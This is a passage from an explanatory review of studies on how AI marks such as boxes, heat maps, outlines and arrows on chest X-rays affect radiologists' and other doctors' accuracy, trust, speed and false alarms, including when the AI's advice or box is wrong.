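| False alarms after a wrong "Abnormal" (8 films) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The four cancers were easy to see, since the radiologists missed almost none of them without AI. When the AI wrongly labeled them "Normal", the radiologists missed about a third. They missed only about a fifth when the AI's "Abnormal" verdicts came with a box, a statistically significant difference from the bare verdict (p = 0.04). False alarms also fell slightly with the box, from 86.0% to 80.5%, but not significantly (p = 0.19). The paper nevertheless lists both improvements among its key points.

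Deleting the verdict from the record, with no change to the image, lowered false alarms by the same estimated 5.5 percentage points as the box did, and in this case the difference was significant.

### Four films, and a box that was never on them

Five radiologists each read four films, which gives 20 judgements per condition. The published percentages come from a statistical model and don't correspond exactly to whole numbers, but 33.0% of 20 is between six and seven misses, and 20.7% is about four. The benefit is two or three fewer misses. The false-alarm rates are based on 40 judgements per condition, and the box changed the number of false alarms by about two.

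Another weakness is that the session with boxes came last, after the radiologists had already read every film three times. The sessions were almost four months apart on average, so the radiologists probably remembered few individual films, but they had become familiar with the task and might have grown warier of AI verdicts. Bernstein and colleagues had a good reason for putting the boxes last, because radiologists who had seen them might have remembered their locations in a later session. They would have needed a separate group of radiologists for each display to avoid both problems.

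The result is also hard to explain. Boxes appeared only on films with an "Abnormal" verdict, so the four cancers wrongly labeled "Normal" looked the same in both conditions. If the boxes helped radiologists on these films, they must have done so indirectly.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes reduced the radiologists' mental load. A radiologist who does not have to search an abnormal film for the suspicious area may have more attention left for films without a box. In this experiment, 49 of the 90 films had a box, so boxes could save searching on more than half of them. The software in the British nodule test flagged fewer than one radiograph in five. If this explanation is correct, the benefit would probably be smaller in a hospital with so few flagged films.

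Boxes might also have changed how much the radiologists trusted the program. A box lets a radiologist see that the program has flagged an ordinary rib, which the word "Abnormal" alone would not show. A radiologist who noticed a few such errors might start to doubt the "Normal" verdicts too. But the radiologists still recommended a CT scan for about four-fifths of the healthy patients whose films had a box, so they can't have recognised many of the errors. Practice is at least as plausible as either explanation, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the three.

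The evidence is stronger for correct verdicts. The AI correctly labelled 41 cancers "Abnormal", which gives 205 judgements per condition, and the radiologists recommended a CT scan more often when there was a box (p < 0.001). The order of the sessions could have contributed to this difference too. The radiologists did not have to point to the cancer, so some may have suspected the wrong spot, although the CT scan would probably have found the cancer anyway.

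### Why radiologists accepted so many wrong boxes

The 80.5% false alarm rate is far higher than the 30% for circled tumour-free spots in Krupinski's experiments or the roughly 5% for false marks in De Boo's study.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of films. The films of the eight healthy patients looked suspicious enough that the radiologists recommended CT about half the time without AI, and the verdict and box together added about 29 percentage points to that rate. Recommending a scan also requires less certainty than reporting a nodule.

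The radiologists also had more reason to trust the verdicts, because 41 of the 49 "Abnormal" verdicts were correct (84%), compared with about one in five marks in De Boo's study.

Real software can raise false alarms among ordinary patients too. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in Munich in which five radiologists read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients, once without AI and once with each of four commercial programs. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several combinations of radiologist and program were less accurate than the radiologist alone because of extra false positives. The study did not compare displays, so it doesn't show whether a different kind of mark would have prevented them.

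### A score with and without a heat map

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, avoided the problem of session order by randomly assigning each radiologist to one of the two displays. They analysed data from 113 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.5 years in the job. Working online, each looked for lung lesions in the same 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one lesion.

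One group saw a score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 meant that the AI suspected a lesion. The other group saw the same score and a heat map of the areas that had most influenced it. Both groups could enlarge part of the X-ray by moving the mouse over it. This let the heat map group inspect a highlighted area closely while still seeing the rest of the chest, but the experiment did not test whether the zoom helped.

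The AI was a real program, and it was wrong on five films, missing two of the seven with lesions and wrongly flagging three of the 43 without. The averages below were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Average per radiologist | Score alone | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Films with lesions detected, of 7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| False alarms, of 43 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| Correct where the AI was right, of 45 | 32.6 | 36.9 |
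| Correct where the AI was wrong, of 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The heat map prevented about four false alarms per radiologist without reducing the number of lesions found. The paper's main measure, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.1% to 83.8%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points. This is much better evidence than Bernstein's that showing location helps, because the study included far more radiologists and neither group had more practice than the other.

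The heat map must have helped mainly by stopping radiologists from overruling the AI when it correctly scored a healthy patient as normal. Radiologists who saw only the score missed, on average, fewer than one film with a lesion, so the heat map could add little there. The AI had also flagged only three healthy patients, and the heat map didn't improve radiologists' overall performance on the five films where the AI was wrong.

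It isn't obvious how a heat map does that. Perhaps a radiologist who was worried about a shadow could see that it had contributed little to the AI's score, and felt able to dismiss it. If so, showing location can help even when the AI has found nothing, but only if the software also displays a map for normal films. A box or crop that appears only with a positive finding would not have this effect.

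Senoner and colleagues expected heat maps to help people overrule the AI when it was wrong. The radiologists overruled 57.7% of its errors with the score alone and 50.8% with the heat map. Five films are too few to show that heat maps make radiologists worse at catching errors, but the results show no sign of the expected improvement. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that heat maps helped experts overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only in a parallel experiment at a Siemens factory, where workers inspecting circuit boards overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors with a heat map and 86.4% without. A missing component is probably easy to confirm once someone looks in the right place, whereas a shadow on an X-ray can remain ambiguous.

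The heat map did not make the radiologists faster either. They took a median of about 10 to 11 seconds per film in both groups. This does not support the idea that a mark reduces search effort, although a person can work less hard without finishing sooner. Clinicians may expect a larger time saving. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), the 33 doctors and medical students surveyed gave a box 3.36 out of 5 for speeding up diagnosis, compared with 2.64 for an AI diagnosis with no explanation.

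### Arrows for radiologists and other doctors

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine from the United States and Canada. Each doctor reviewed eight cases with a short patient history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The doctors could open each image in a browser-based viewer with zoom and other standard tools.

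The analysis used only six cases, because one X-ray was normal and had no finding to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another. With arrows, accuracy rose by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). For the non-radiologists, that is roughly one more correct diagnosis in every 18 cases.

A significant result for non-radiologists and a non-significant one for radiologists do not establish that location matters more to non-radiologists. The two gains differ by only 2.25 points, and the study recruited fewer doctors than planned. Radiologists also had less room to improve because they got most cases right without arrows. On the hardest case, arrows seemed to help them considerably. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that radiologists may have gained less because written findings are enough for them to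 know where to look.

A bigger limitation is how the study measured accuracy. All the advice was correct, and the researchers counted doctors as accurate if they agreed with it, so a doctor who accepted all of it without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the arrows helped doctors see the abnormality or just made the advice more persuasive. It also can't show whether arrows would make wrong advice more convincing.

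The researchers wrote the advice themselves, but told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. In their statistical model, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.30 when the advice was attributed to the radiologist and by about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57) when it was attributed to AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the benefit for AI advice may be smaller than the overall figures, which combine both sources.

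### An overlay that radiologists liked

In their Melbourne study, *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) found no clear benefit from showing a finding's location. Ten radiologists read 140 chest X-rays, 81 of them with a nodule or mass, using a commercial AI program that displayed its results in three ways. They had 25 seconds per X-ray.

| Display | AUC |
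|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 |
| Text | 0.87 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 |

Only the text display was significantly better than no AI. The overlay always came with a confidence score, so the fair comparison is with the display that had the score but no overlay, and it slightly favours the overlay (0.80 against 0.77). The more complex displays may have helped less because of the score, or because radiologists didn't have time to take them in. The study can't settle this because no display combined text and overlay without the score.

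Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the overlay, although they performed better with text alone. Royal Melbourne Hospital's *Artificial intelligence changes the way radiologists read scans* quotes Tang's warning against "designing UIs simply based on user preference".

### What the mark adds when the AI is right or wrong

When the AI is right, a mark on the full image usually makes clinicians more likely to agree with it. In Senoner's study, radiologists followed 82.1% of correct predictions when they saw a heat map and 72.4% when they didn't. Radiologists in Bernstein's study acted on more of the correctly flagged cancers when there was a box, and non-radiologists in Gaube's accepted more correct diagnoses when there were arrows. The three experiments used different marks, so they don't show which kind works best.

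There is only weak evidence that marking a finding helps clinicians reject a wrong "abnormal", although this is where a mark should help most, because the clinician can look at the marked area and see that it is normal. In Bernstein's study, the box lowered false alarms by an amount that could be due to chance, and in Senoner's, heat maps did not help radiologists overrule errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 457 hospital clinicians, likewise found that image explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased AI.

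When AI wrongly calls a chest X-ray normal, most software has no finding to mark or crop. The clinician can then find the disease only by searching the full radiograph, and some may search only briefly. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, an interview study about an AI program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, one doctor liked being able to discharge patients with clearly normal X-rays "much faster". Another pointed out that a patient might have to come back if the doctor missed an AI error.

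If a mark makes clinicians follow the AI more often whether the AI is right or wrong, the mark's overall value depends on how often the AI is right. In Senoner's experiment, the heat map raised the share of correct readings by 9.7 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by 6.9 points where the AI was wrong. If both effects were real and held elsewhere, they would cancel out when the AI was right on about 42% of films. Most software easily exceeds that, because most films are normal and the software correctly leaves most of those unflagged.

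Among flagged films alone, a mark that made every flag more persuasive could do more harm than good, because most flags in the British test were false. Senoner's experiment had three wrongly flagged films and Bernstein's had eight, too few to reliably estimate how a mark changes clinicians' response to a false flag.

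## Outline, heat map or both on the full image

Hong and colleagues, at Seoul National University Hospital, compared three styles of AI mark (an outline, a heat map and the two combined) using the same program and set of films. Every style kept the full radiograph on the screen, so the experiment provides no evidence about cropping.

### Three mark styles on 249 emergency radiographs

The films came from 249 patients who went to the emergency department in the first half of 2017 with symptoms such as breathlessness, chest pain or fever, and who also had a CT scan there. Five radiologists in their first to third year of training read the films, knowing each patient's main complaint. They decided whether each film showed anything that needed further tests or treatment, and described up to three findings.

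- The outline followed the boundary of the suspected abnormality, with the confidence score printed beside it.
- The heat map tinted the area, from blue for a low score to red for a high one.
- The combined display showed the outline, the printed score and the colour together.

Each trainee read every film three times, once with each style, at least a month apart. The order of the styles varied at random from film to film, so practice could not favour one style the way it may have favoured the boxes in Bernstein's study. Trainees got credit for an abnormal film only if they correctly identified at least one of its main abnormalities. The radiologist who set the reference standard from the CT scans left out anything invisible on the X-ray, so readers could in principle have seen every abnormality they missed.

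| | Outline | Heat map | Both | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Specificity | 89.4% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 70.1% |
| Abnormalities detected | 63.9% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 81.4% |

Trainees did better with the combined display than with the outline, in sensitivity (p = 0.007) and in the share of abnormalities they detected (p = 0.004). They also detected a larger share with the heat map than with the outline (p = 0.043), but the heat map's advantage in sensitivity could be due to chance. The heat map and the combined display did not differ significantly on any measure.

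The gain was small. Compared with the outline, the combined display led to 26 more correct readings of abnormal films, about five per trainee, and two more false alarms across all five trainees. If colour had only made the trainees more willing to report findings, false alarms should have risen more. However, specificity covers only the 87 normal films. A trainee who correctly reported pneumonia but also reported a nodule that wasn't there would not have scored lower on any of the three measures.

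Sensitivity varied more between trainees than between display styles. With outlines, the trainees' sensitivities had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, while the best and worst styles differed by 3.3 points. The trainees differed least from one another with the combined display, but five people are too few to show that it makes readers more consistent.

### Gains in hazy shadowing, none in nodules

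Five trainees read each film, so there were five chances to detect each abnormality. The last column of this table likewise counts each correct AI mark once for each trainee who saw it.

| Finding | Chances | Outline | Heat map | Both | Correct AI marks seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy or dense shadowing | 445 | 290 | 305 | 313 | 400 |
| Nodule or mass | 145 | 89 | 83 | 89 | 105 |
| Fluid around the lung | 160 | 117 | 124 | 118 | 110 |
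| Interstitial disease | 65 | 34 | 38 | 37 | 65 |
| Pneumothorax | 35 | 29 | 34 | 34 | 35 |

Hazy or dense shadowing accounts for 23 of the 31 extra detections with the combined display. Such shadowing often has no clear edge, so a tinted area may show it better than a line.

The outline did worst for pneumothorax (p = 0.040 against either of the other styles). An outline around a pneumothorax could obscure the thin line at the lung's edge that readers look for. But only seven patients had a pneumothorax, and with 18 comparisons across six types of finding, roughly one should reach that level of significance by chance.

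Trainees detected six fewer nodules with the heat map alone than with the outline or the combined display, but the difference was not significant and may be due to chance. If it is real, colour hiding the nodules does not explain it well, because the combined display had the same colour. Hong and colleagues suggest that readers may neglect a mark shown in blue, which indicates a low score. An outline makes doubtful and confident findings equally prominent, which would explain why trainees detected more nodules when it was added to the heat map.

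### Correct marks that the trainees rejected

The AI alone correctly identified an abnormality on 137 of the 162 abnormal films. The trainees, who could see the AI's marks in the combined display, did so on about 115 on average. Even if they found nothing that the AI had missed, they must have passed over its correct marks on at least 22 films, or 16% of the 137. The true share is probably higher, because the trainees detected more of the fluid around the lungs than the AI did and so must have found some of it themselves.

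The AI marked all 13 cases of interstitial disease, a thickening of the lung's supporting tissue, so every miss was a failure to act on a correct mark. With the combined display, trainees missed the disease 28 times out of 65. Some may have accepted the mark but described the disease wrongly, or seen the shadow and thought it unimportant.

The trainees rejected false marks much more often. The AI flagged 26 of the 87 normal films, while the trainees called about ten abnormal, so they dismissed its marks on at least 60% of the wrongly flagged films. Their checking did separate correct marks from false ones, but it did not raise the share of films read correctly, which was 77.0% with the combined display and 77.8% for Hong's AI alone. The trainees raised fewer false alarms than the AI but missed more disease.

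That trade-off looks better where disease is rare. If 20 of 1,000 films were abnormal and the rates stayed the same, trainees using the combined display would find about 14 of the 20 and raise 108 false alarms. The AI alone would find 17 and raise 293. A higher cut-off for the confidence score would also reduce the AI's false alarms but lower its sensitivity somewhat, so this comparison does not show whether the trainees separated correct marks from false ones better than a higher cut-off would have.

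Hong's experiment had no session without AI, so it can't show how many detections the marks added. In a larger study at Massachusetts General Hospital, two attending radiologists, two fellows and two residents read 497 chest X-rays with and without a later version of the same company's software (Morton, 2022, *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*).

| Finding | Readers without AI | Readers with AI | AI alone |
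|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 56.7% | 62.9% | 82.5% |
| Pneumonia | 67.3% | 71.9% | 88.7% |
| Fluid around the lung | 88.9% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 79.2% | 96.5% | 100% |

The readers accepted nearly all the pneumothorax marks, but they improved by only about six points on nodules, where the AI was about 26 points ahead of them. A faint nodule is probably harder to confirm than a pneumothorax, and De Boo's readers were also reluctant to accept correct marks on faint nodules.

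A display that persuades readers to accept more correct marks may also lead them to accept more false ones. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, one radiologist accepted 99% of the correct boxes and also 8 of the 12 false boxes on normal films. The other two accepted 83% and 85% of the correct boxes and only one false box each. All three saw the same style of box, so the difference came from the readers. The software's accuracy also matters. According to the Radiological Society of North America, researchers studying lung cancer detection found that people were more easily swayed by AI that performed well.

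### What colour adds and what it covers

A translucent heat map mixes its colour with the radiograph. At 40% opacity, each pixel on the screen is

0.6 × radiograph + 0.4 × colour

Under a heat map, two neighbouring points that differ by 10 steps of brightness on the original can differ by only 6, which makes a faint border harder to see. If the colour fades towards the edge of the marked area, it also adds a gradual change in brightness that resembles the soft edge of a nodule. An outline covers only the pixels under the line, and it also works on the greyscale monitors that some radiologists use.

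However, colour attracts attention quickly and shows the confidence score without text. Hong and colleagues attribute the better detection with heat maps to this extra attention. Showing the score is less clearly an advantage, because it is a poor guide to the probability of disease. An AI developer in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) also warned that a high score does not guarantee that the heat map is in the right place.

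Heat maps also differ in what they show. Hong's software coloured detected abnormalities according to their scores. Other programs, including the one in Senoner's study, colour the areas that most influenced the AI's answer, which may cover only part of the disease or spread well beyond it. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports research in which heat maps of this kind did worse than clinicians at locating findings on chest X-rays.

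This difference may explain why heat maps did so badly in the survey by Wagner and Schlippe. For ease of understanding, participants rated a box 3.67 out of 5, an AI diagnosis with no explanation 3.24 and a heat map 2.73. For speeding up diagnosis, they rated the heat map 2.06, again below no explanation. They also made the most wrong diagnoses with the heat map, but they saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of display, so a hard case could have produced that result regardless of the display.

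### Preferences for colour and greyscale

Three of Hong's five trainees liked the combined display best, one preferred the outline and one the heat map. They rated the combined display 5 out of 5 for overall preference and each of the others 4. They also rated it higher for visual fatigue, at 3 compared with 2, and did not think it made them faster than the other styles. A slightly tiring display may matter more to someone who reads chest X-rays all day than to someone taking part in an experiment.

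The most popular style in this study was also the most accurate, whereas radiologists in the Melbourne experiment by Tang and colleagues preferred the overlay but did better with text. Because this study had only five trainees, the match between preference and accuracy could be a coincidence.

Doctors at another South Korean hospital were divided over whether heat maps should be in colour or greyscale. The hospital had run the same company's software on all adult chest X-rays since March 2020. The first version used colour heat maps, and its replacement a year later used greyscale ones. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that 59% of clinicians preferred colour, while 69% of radiologists preferred greyscale. Only 13 radiologists completed the survey, so their majority was nine to four. Both majorities were small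 enough that opinion in each group could have been evenly split.

The questionnaire had no open-ended questions, so doctors could not explain their choice. Radiologists may prefer greyscale because they inspect the marked tissue closely, while clinicians may want to find the flagged area quickly. When asked which AI results they mainly used, 69% of doctors chose the location and only 25% chose the score for each abnormality, which suggests that conveying confidence is not the main purpose of a mark.

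The software in the 497-radiograph study had four display modes: a colour heat map, a greyscale contour map, a combination of the two, and a single-colour map. The study compared reading with and without AI but didn't compare the modes, so its gains can't be attributed to any particular one.

### Switching the mark off

A reader who can remove the mark can use its colour to find the spot, then judge the spot with nothing covering it. Kuo (2025), in *AI in medical imaging*, describes a retired chest physician in Taiwan who opened an X-ray on a new viewing system and found a red dot over the area he needed to see, with no way to move, dim or remove it. This is a second-hand story in an opinion piece, and it doesn't show how common such systems are.

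Radiologists who use AI every day ask for the same control. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand, each with four years' experience of AI for chest X-rays, and 10 AI experts. Many of the radiologists wanted to form their own impression before bringing up the marks. One suggested a single click to lay the heat map over the original, and wanted the marked and unmarked images to be the same size for easy comparison. Another was annoyed when the software produced a separate heat map for every tiny finding.

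The hospital in the survey by Shin and colleagues achieved much of this without a switch. Its system stored the AI-marked image after the unmarked radiograph, and doctors scrolled down to it when they wanted to see the AI's findings.

No chest X-ray experiment appears to have compared removable marks with permanent ones. De Boo's readers could all switch their marks on and off, so none had to work with marks that stayed on. The closest evidence comes from breast X-rays. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with a system that hid each mark and its score until the reader asked about that location. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* (2012) reports that radiologists detected cancerous masses more accurately when the marks stayed hidden until needed.

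Besides leaving the tissue uncovered, that system made the radiologists choose the suspicious places themselves. Swensson's results suggest that people are better at judging places they chose themselves than places someone else picked, so the advantage may have come from the unaided search rather than the clear view. A mark that appears only on request also can't help with a nodule the reader never looks at. Showing all the remaining marks after the reader's own search would point the reader to those nodules, but the reader would then be judging places the software had chosen.

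## When the AI's advice or its box is wrong

Gaube and colleagues tested arrows on X-rays using only correct advice. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues gave doctors both correct and incorrect advice, in an experiment described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters of them were residents.

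### Wrong advice with a box or an example film

Each doctor read eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history. They first opened each X-ray without advice, then saw a suggested diagnosis, supposedly from an AI program that performed as well as experts. Radiologists had in fact written the suggestions, which were correct for six cases and wrong for two chosen at random.

One group saw a box on the X-ray around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own. Doctors in both groups could reopen the full X-ray at any time and could accept, edit or reject the suggestion.

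| | Box on the X-ray | Example film |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis after correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was correct, doctors who saw a box were right 7.5 percentage points more often than those who did not (p < 0.001). When it was wrong, both groups were right only about a quarter of the time, and the 2.5-point difference between them could be due to chance. With only 429 readings of wrong advice, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

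Whether the advice was correct affected accuracy far more than how it was displayed. Accuracy was 69 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice in the box group, and 59 points lower in the other group. Like Bernstein's radiologists, these doctors often followed advice they should have rejected. Some would have misread the X-ray anyway, but none of the doctors gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the help from correct advice can't be separated from the harm from wrong advice.

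The researchers also calculated a score for "simple trust", which measures how quickly a doctor's diagnosis moves towards or away from the AI's advice. Trust was higher when doctors saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. RSNA quotes Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, as saying that these doctors "tended to trust the AI diagnosis more quickly".

However, this score can rise because doctors answer faster, even if no more of them agree with the advice. If three doctors in four accept a wrong suggestion and one rejects it, net agreement is 50%. A simplified version of the score would then be 2.1% per second if they take 23.5 seconds and 2.6% per second if they take 19.6 seconds. The two groups were right about equally often after wrong advice, so the result is stronger evidence that boxes speed up the acceptance of wrong advice than that they make it more common.

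The experiment also doesn't show whether a box is better or worse than no mark, because every doctor saw either a box or an example film. The individual cases don't show a consistent effect of boxes on errors. When the advice wrongly reported pneumonia on a healthy patient's X-ray, 6 of 28 doctors gave the right answer with a box, compared with 11 of 28 with an example film. When it wrongly reported a lung nodule on an X-ray with a rib fracture, the box group did better, with 6 of 27 doctors correct compared with 2 of 31.

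### Less precise boxes at lower confidence

Each suggestion came with a random confidence level from 65% to 94%. The radiologists who prepared the boxes made them more precise when the level was 80% or higher and less precise when it was lower. For example, they made both kinds of box for the same pneumonia in the upper right lung, and the suggested diagnosis was correct with both.

The experiment tested wrong diagnoses and imprecise boxes, but not a correct diagnosis with a box in the wrong part of the chest.

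When the advice was correct, boxes helped more than example films only at high confidence for non-radiologists and only at low confidence for radiologists. The reason is unclear because the example films also changed with confidence, showing classic cases of the disease when it was high and subtle ones when it was low. Radiologists may have done better with boxes at low confidence partly because the example films were less useful.

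Real software may not link confidence to location in this way. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI systems with yes-or-no questions about X-rays. They then altered the images, for example by blacking out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. The systems that used the image were no more confident when a correct answer depended on that area than when it did not.

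One language model that never received the X-rays still scored 91.8% on a set of questions in which every finding was present, because it nearly always answered yes. These systems did not draw boxes in the study, but the result shows that an AI can name a finding correctly without locating it.

### False findings, location errors and naming errors

AI can be wrong about a finding in at least three ways:

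- **False finding:** the AI reports an abnormality that is not there, such as a nodule where a blood vessel runs towards the detector.
- **Location error:** the finding is real, but the AI marks the wrong place.
- **Naming error:** the AI marks a real abnormality but gives it the wrong name, such as calling pneumonia a tumour.

| Error | Tight crop | Context view | Full-image mark |
|---|---|---|---|
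| False finding | Reveals it if the normal structure is recognisable up close | Adds nearby ribs and the branches of vessels | Adds a comparison with the other lung |
| Location error | Looks like a false finding | Reveals it if the real finding lies within the margin | Keeps the real finding on the screen |
| Naming error | Shows texture and edges, if the crop is large enough | Adds nearby signs, such as a blurred heart border | Adds signs elsewhere in the chest |

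Location errors are the strongest argument against showing a tight crop alone. If the AI's box is around normal tissue, like the circled rib in the British nodule test, a clinician who sees only the crop can't tell whether there is disease elsewhere on the X-ray.

*Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* included a small test of this situation on full X-rays. On 12 films, the nodule had no box but a false box appeared elsewhere. Another 12 films had a nodule but no boxes. Three radiologists read all the films with the boxes displayed, then again without them at least two weeks later. The counts for the films with a misplaced box are calculated from the published sensitivities.

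| Nodules found, of 12 | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced box, boxes displayed | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Same films, boxes hidden | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| No box on the film, other films' boxes displayed | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Same films, boxes hidden | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Radiologist 2 found none of the 12 nodules when the box was in the wrong place, but found eight of them in the session without boxes. This radiologist seems to have been relying on the boxes to find nodules, and in the session with boxes also missed most of the nodules on films that had no box. The misplacement itself may therefore not have been the main cause. The other two radiologists did at least as well with misplaced boxes as without boxes. Readers can therefore recover from a location error when the mark is shown on the full image, but some won't.

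In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's explanation and its diagnosis differ in quality. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with AI diagnoses that were correct 70% of the time. The diagnosis appeared alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both.

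Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from the diagnosis. Some correct diagnoses had poor heat maps, and some wrong diagnoses had good ones. In these mismatched cases, heat maps lowered participants' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points (p < 0.05). The combination of a good heat map and a wrong diagnosis resembles a naming error, in which the clinician sees something abnormal in the marked area and accepts the AI's name for it.

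The 4.9-point figure combines both kinds of mismatch, so it doesn't show how much harm a misplaced heat map does alone. Explanations counted as "poor" if they were rated below the median, so a poor map could be vague or misplaced. The findings included pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, which often cover a large area, but not nodules, for which a small location error matters more.

When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 7.3 points lower with a written explanation alone than with both a written explanation and a heat map. This suggests that showing a location gives clinicians something to check. Yet participants ranked text alone as their favourite display and heat maps alone as their least favourite.

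Wagner and Schlippe found a similar problem with the display their participants rated highest, a box combined with a written report. Half of the AI's diagnoses were false, and 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

Marking each abnormality may also do little to help readers notice that the AI has named the wrong condition when the name depends on several abnormalities together. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied AI that determines how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, readers could use explanations of individual tumours to check those tumours, but not how the AI had combined them into a stage.

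### How far off a box can be

Suppose a nodule is 60 pixels across and the AI draws a box of the same size 45 pixels too far to one side. For simplicity, treat both as squares. One of the location scores that the FDA lists, the shared area divided by the total area covered by the box and the finding, is known as intersection over union (IoU):

- Shared area: 15 × 60 = 900 square pixels
- Total area: 3,600 + 3,600 − 900 = 6,300 square pixels
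- IoU: 900 / 6,300 = 0.14

A tight crop of this box shows a quarter of the nodule, as a strip along one edge. A context view with a margin of one box-width on each side is 180 pixels wide and shows the whole nodule. If the box is 150 pixels off, the nodule starts 90 pixels beyond the edge of the box, but the context view extends only 60 pixels past that edge, so only the full image can show the nodule.

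| Sideways error | IoU | Nodule visible in tight crop | Nodule visible in context view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.50 | 67% | 100% |
| 45 pixels | 0.14 | 25% | 100% |
| 60 pixels | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 90 pixels | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 150 pixels | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the box and nodule are both *w* pixels wide and the context view adds a margin of *m* pixels on each side, the view shows the whole nodule when the box is misplaced by up to *m* pixels, and none of it once the error reaches *w* + *m*.

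An error of 150 pixels is only 2.6 cm at 0.175 mm per pixel, so the box could easily be in the correct lung. A wider margin would then help, with little loss of detail. A margin of 150 pixels on each side would make the crop 360 pixels wide. In a 600-pixel window, the nodule would still be 100 pixels wide, more than the 60 pixels that the detector recorded. But no practical margin would help if the box were in the other lung.

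IoU is a poor guide to choosing the margin because it is zero for every box that does not overlap the nodule, however far away the box is. Errors of 60 and 150 pixels both score zero, although the context view shows the whole nodule at 60 pixels and none of it at 150. A designer would need to know how far the software's boxes usually are from the findings.

*Enhancing Medical Visual Grounding via Knowledge-guided Spatial Prompts* (2026) counts a box as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the test. The box that is 45 pixels off would pass only the 0.1 threshold, although it would make a usable context view.

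### How accurately AI locates findings

The clinicians in Dayanandan and Lall's interviews saw regions that radiologists had drawn, but AI systems are often less accurate. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models to locate nine kinds of finding. They put an eight-by-eight grid over each X-ray, told the model which finding was present and asked for the square where it was most prominent. The answer counted as correct if the finding covered at least half of that square, with a looser rule for a few very small findings.

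| | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| Neural network trained on chest X-rays | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma | 17.7% |
| Random square | 11.9% |

The comparison is approximate because the radiologists and the neural network were scored on a single point instead of a square. The radiologists missed about a fifth of the time, which shows that experts can disagree about where a finding is. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer models may do better.

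A radiologist also reviewed the models' errors. On average, 6.3% of GPT-5's answers were in anatomically implausible places, compared with 18.0% of GPT-4's. On one X-ray, both models put a pneumothorax in the shoulder. A clinician could spot that mistake immediately on the full image, but a box on the wrong part of the lung is harder to recognise as an error because the finding could plausibly have been there.

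The grid was also coarse. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each square would be more than 4 cm across, so choosing the neighbouring square could leave a 1 cm nodule outside the earlier example's context view. Because the researchers told the models what was present, the study didn't measure false findings or naming errors.

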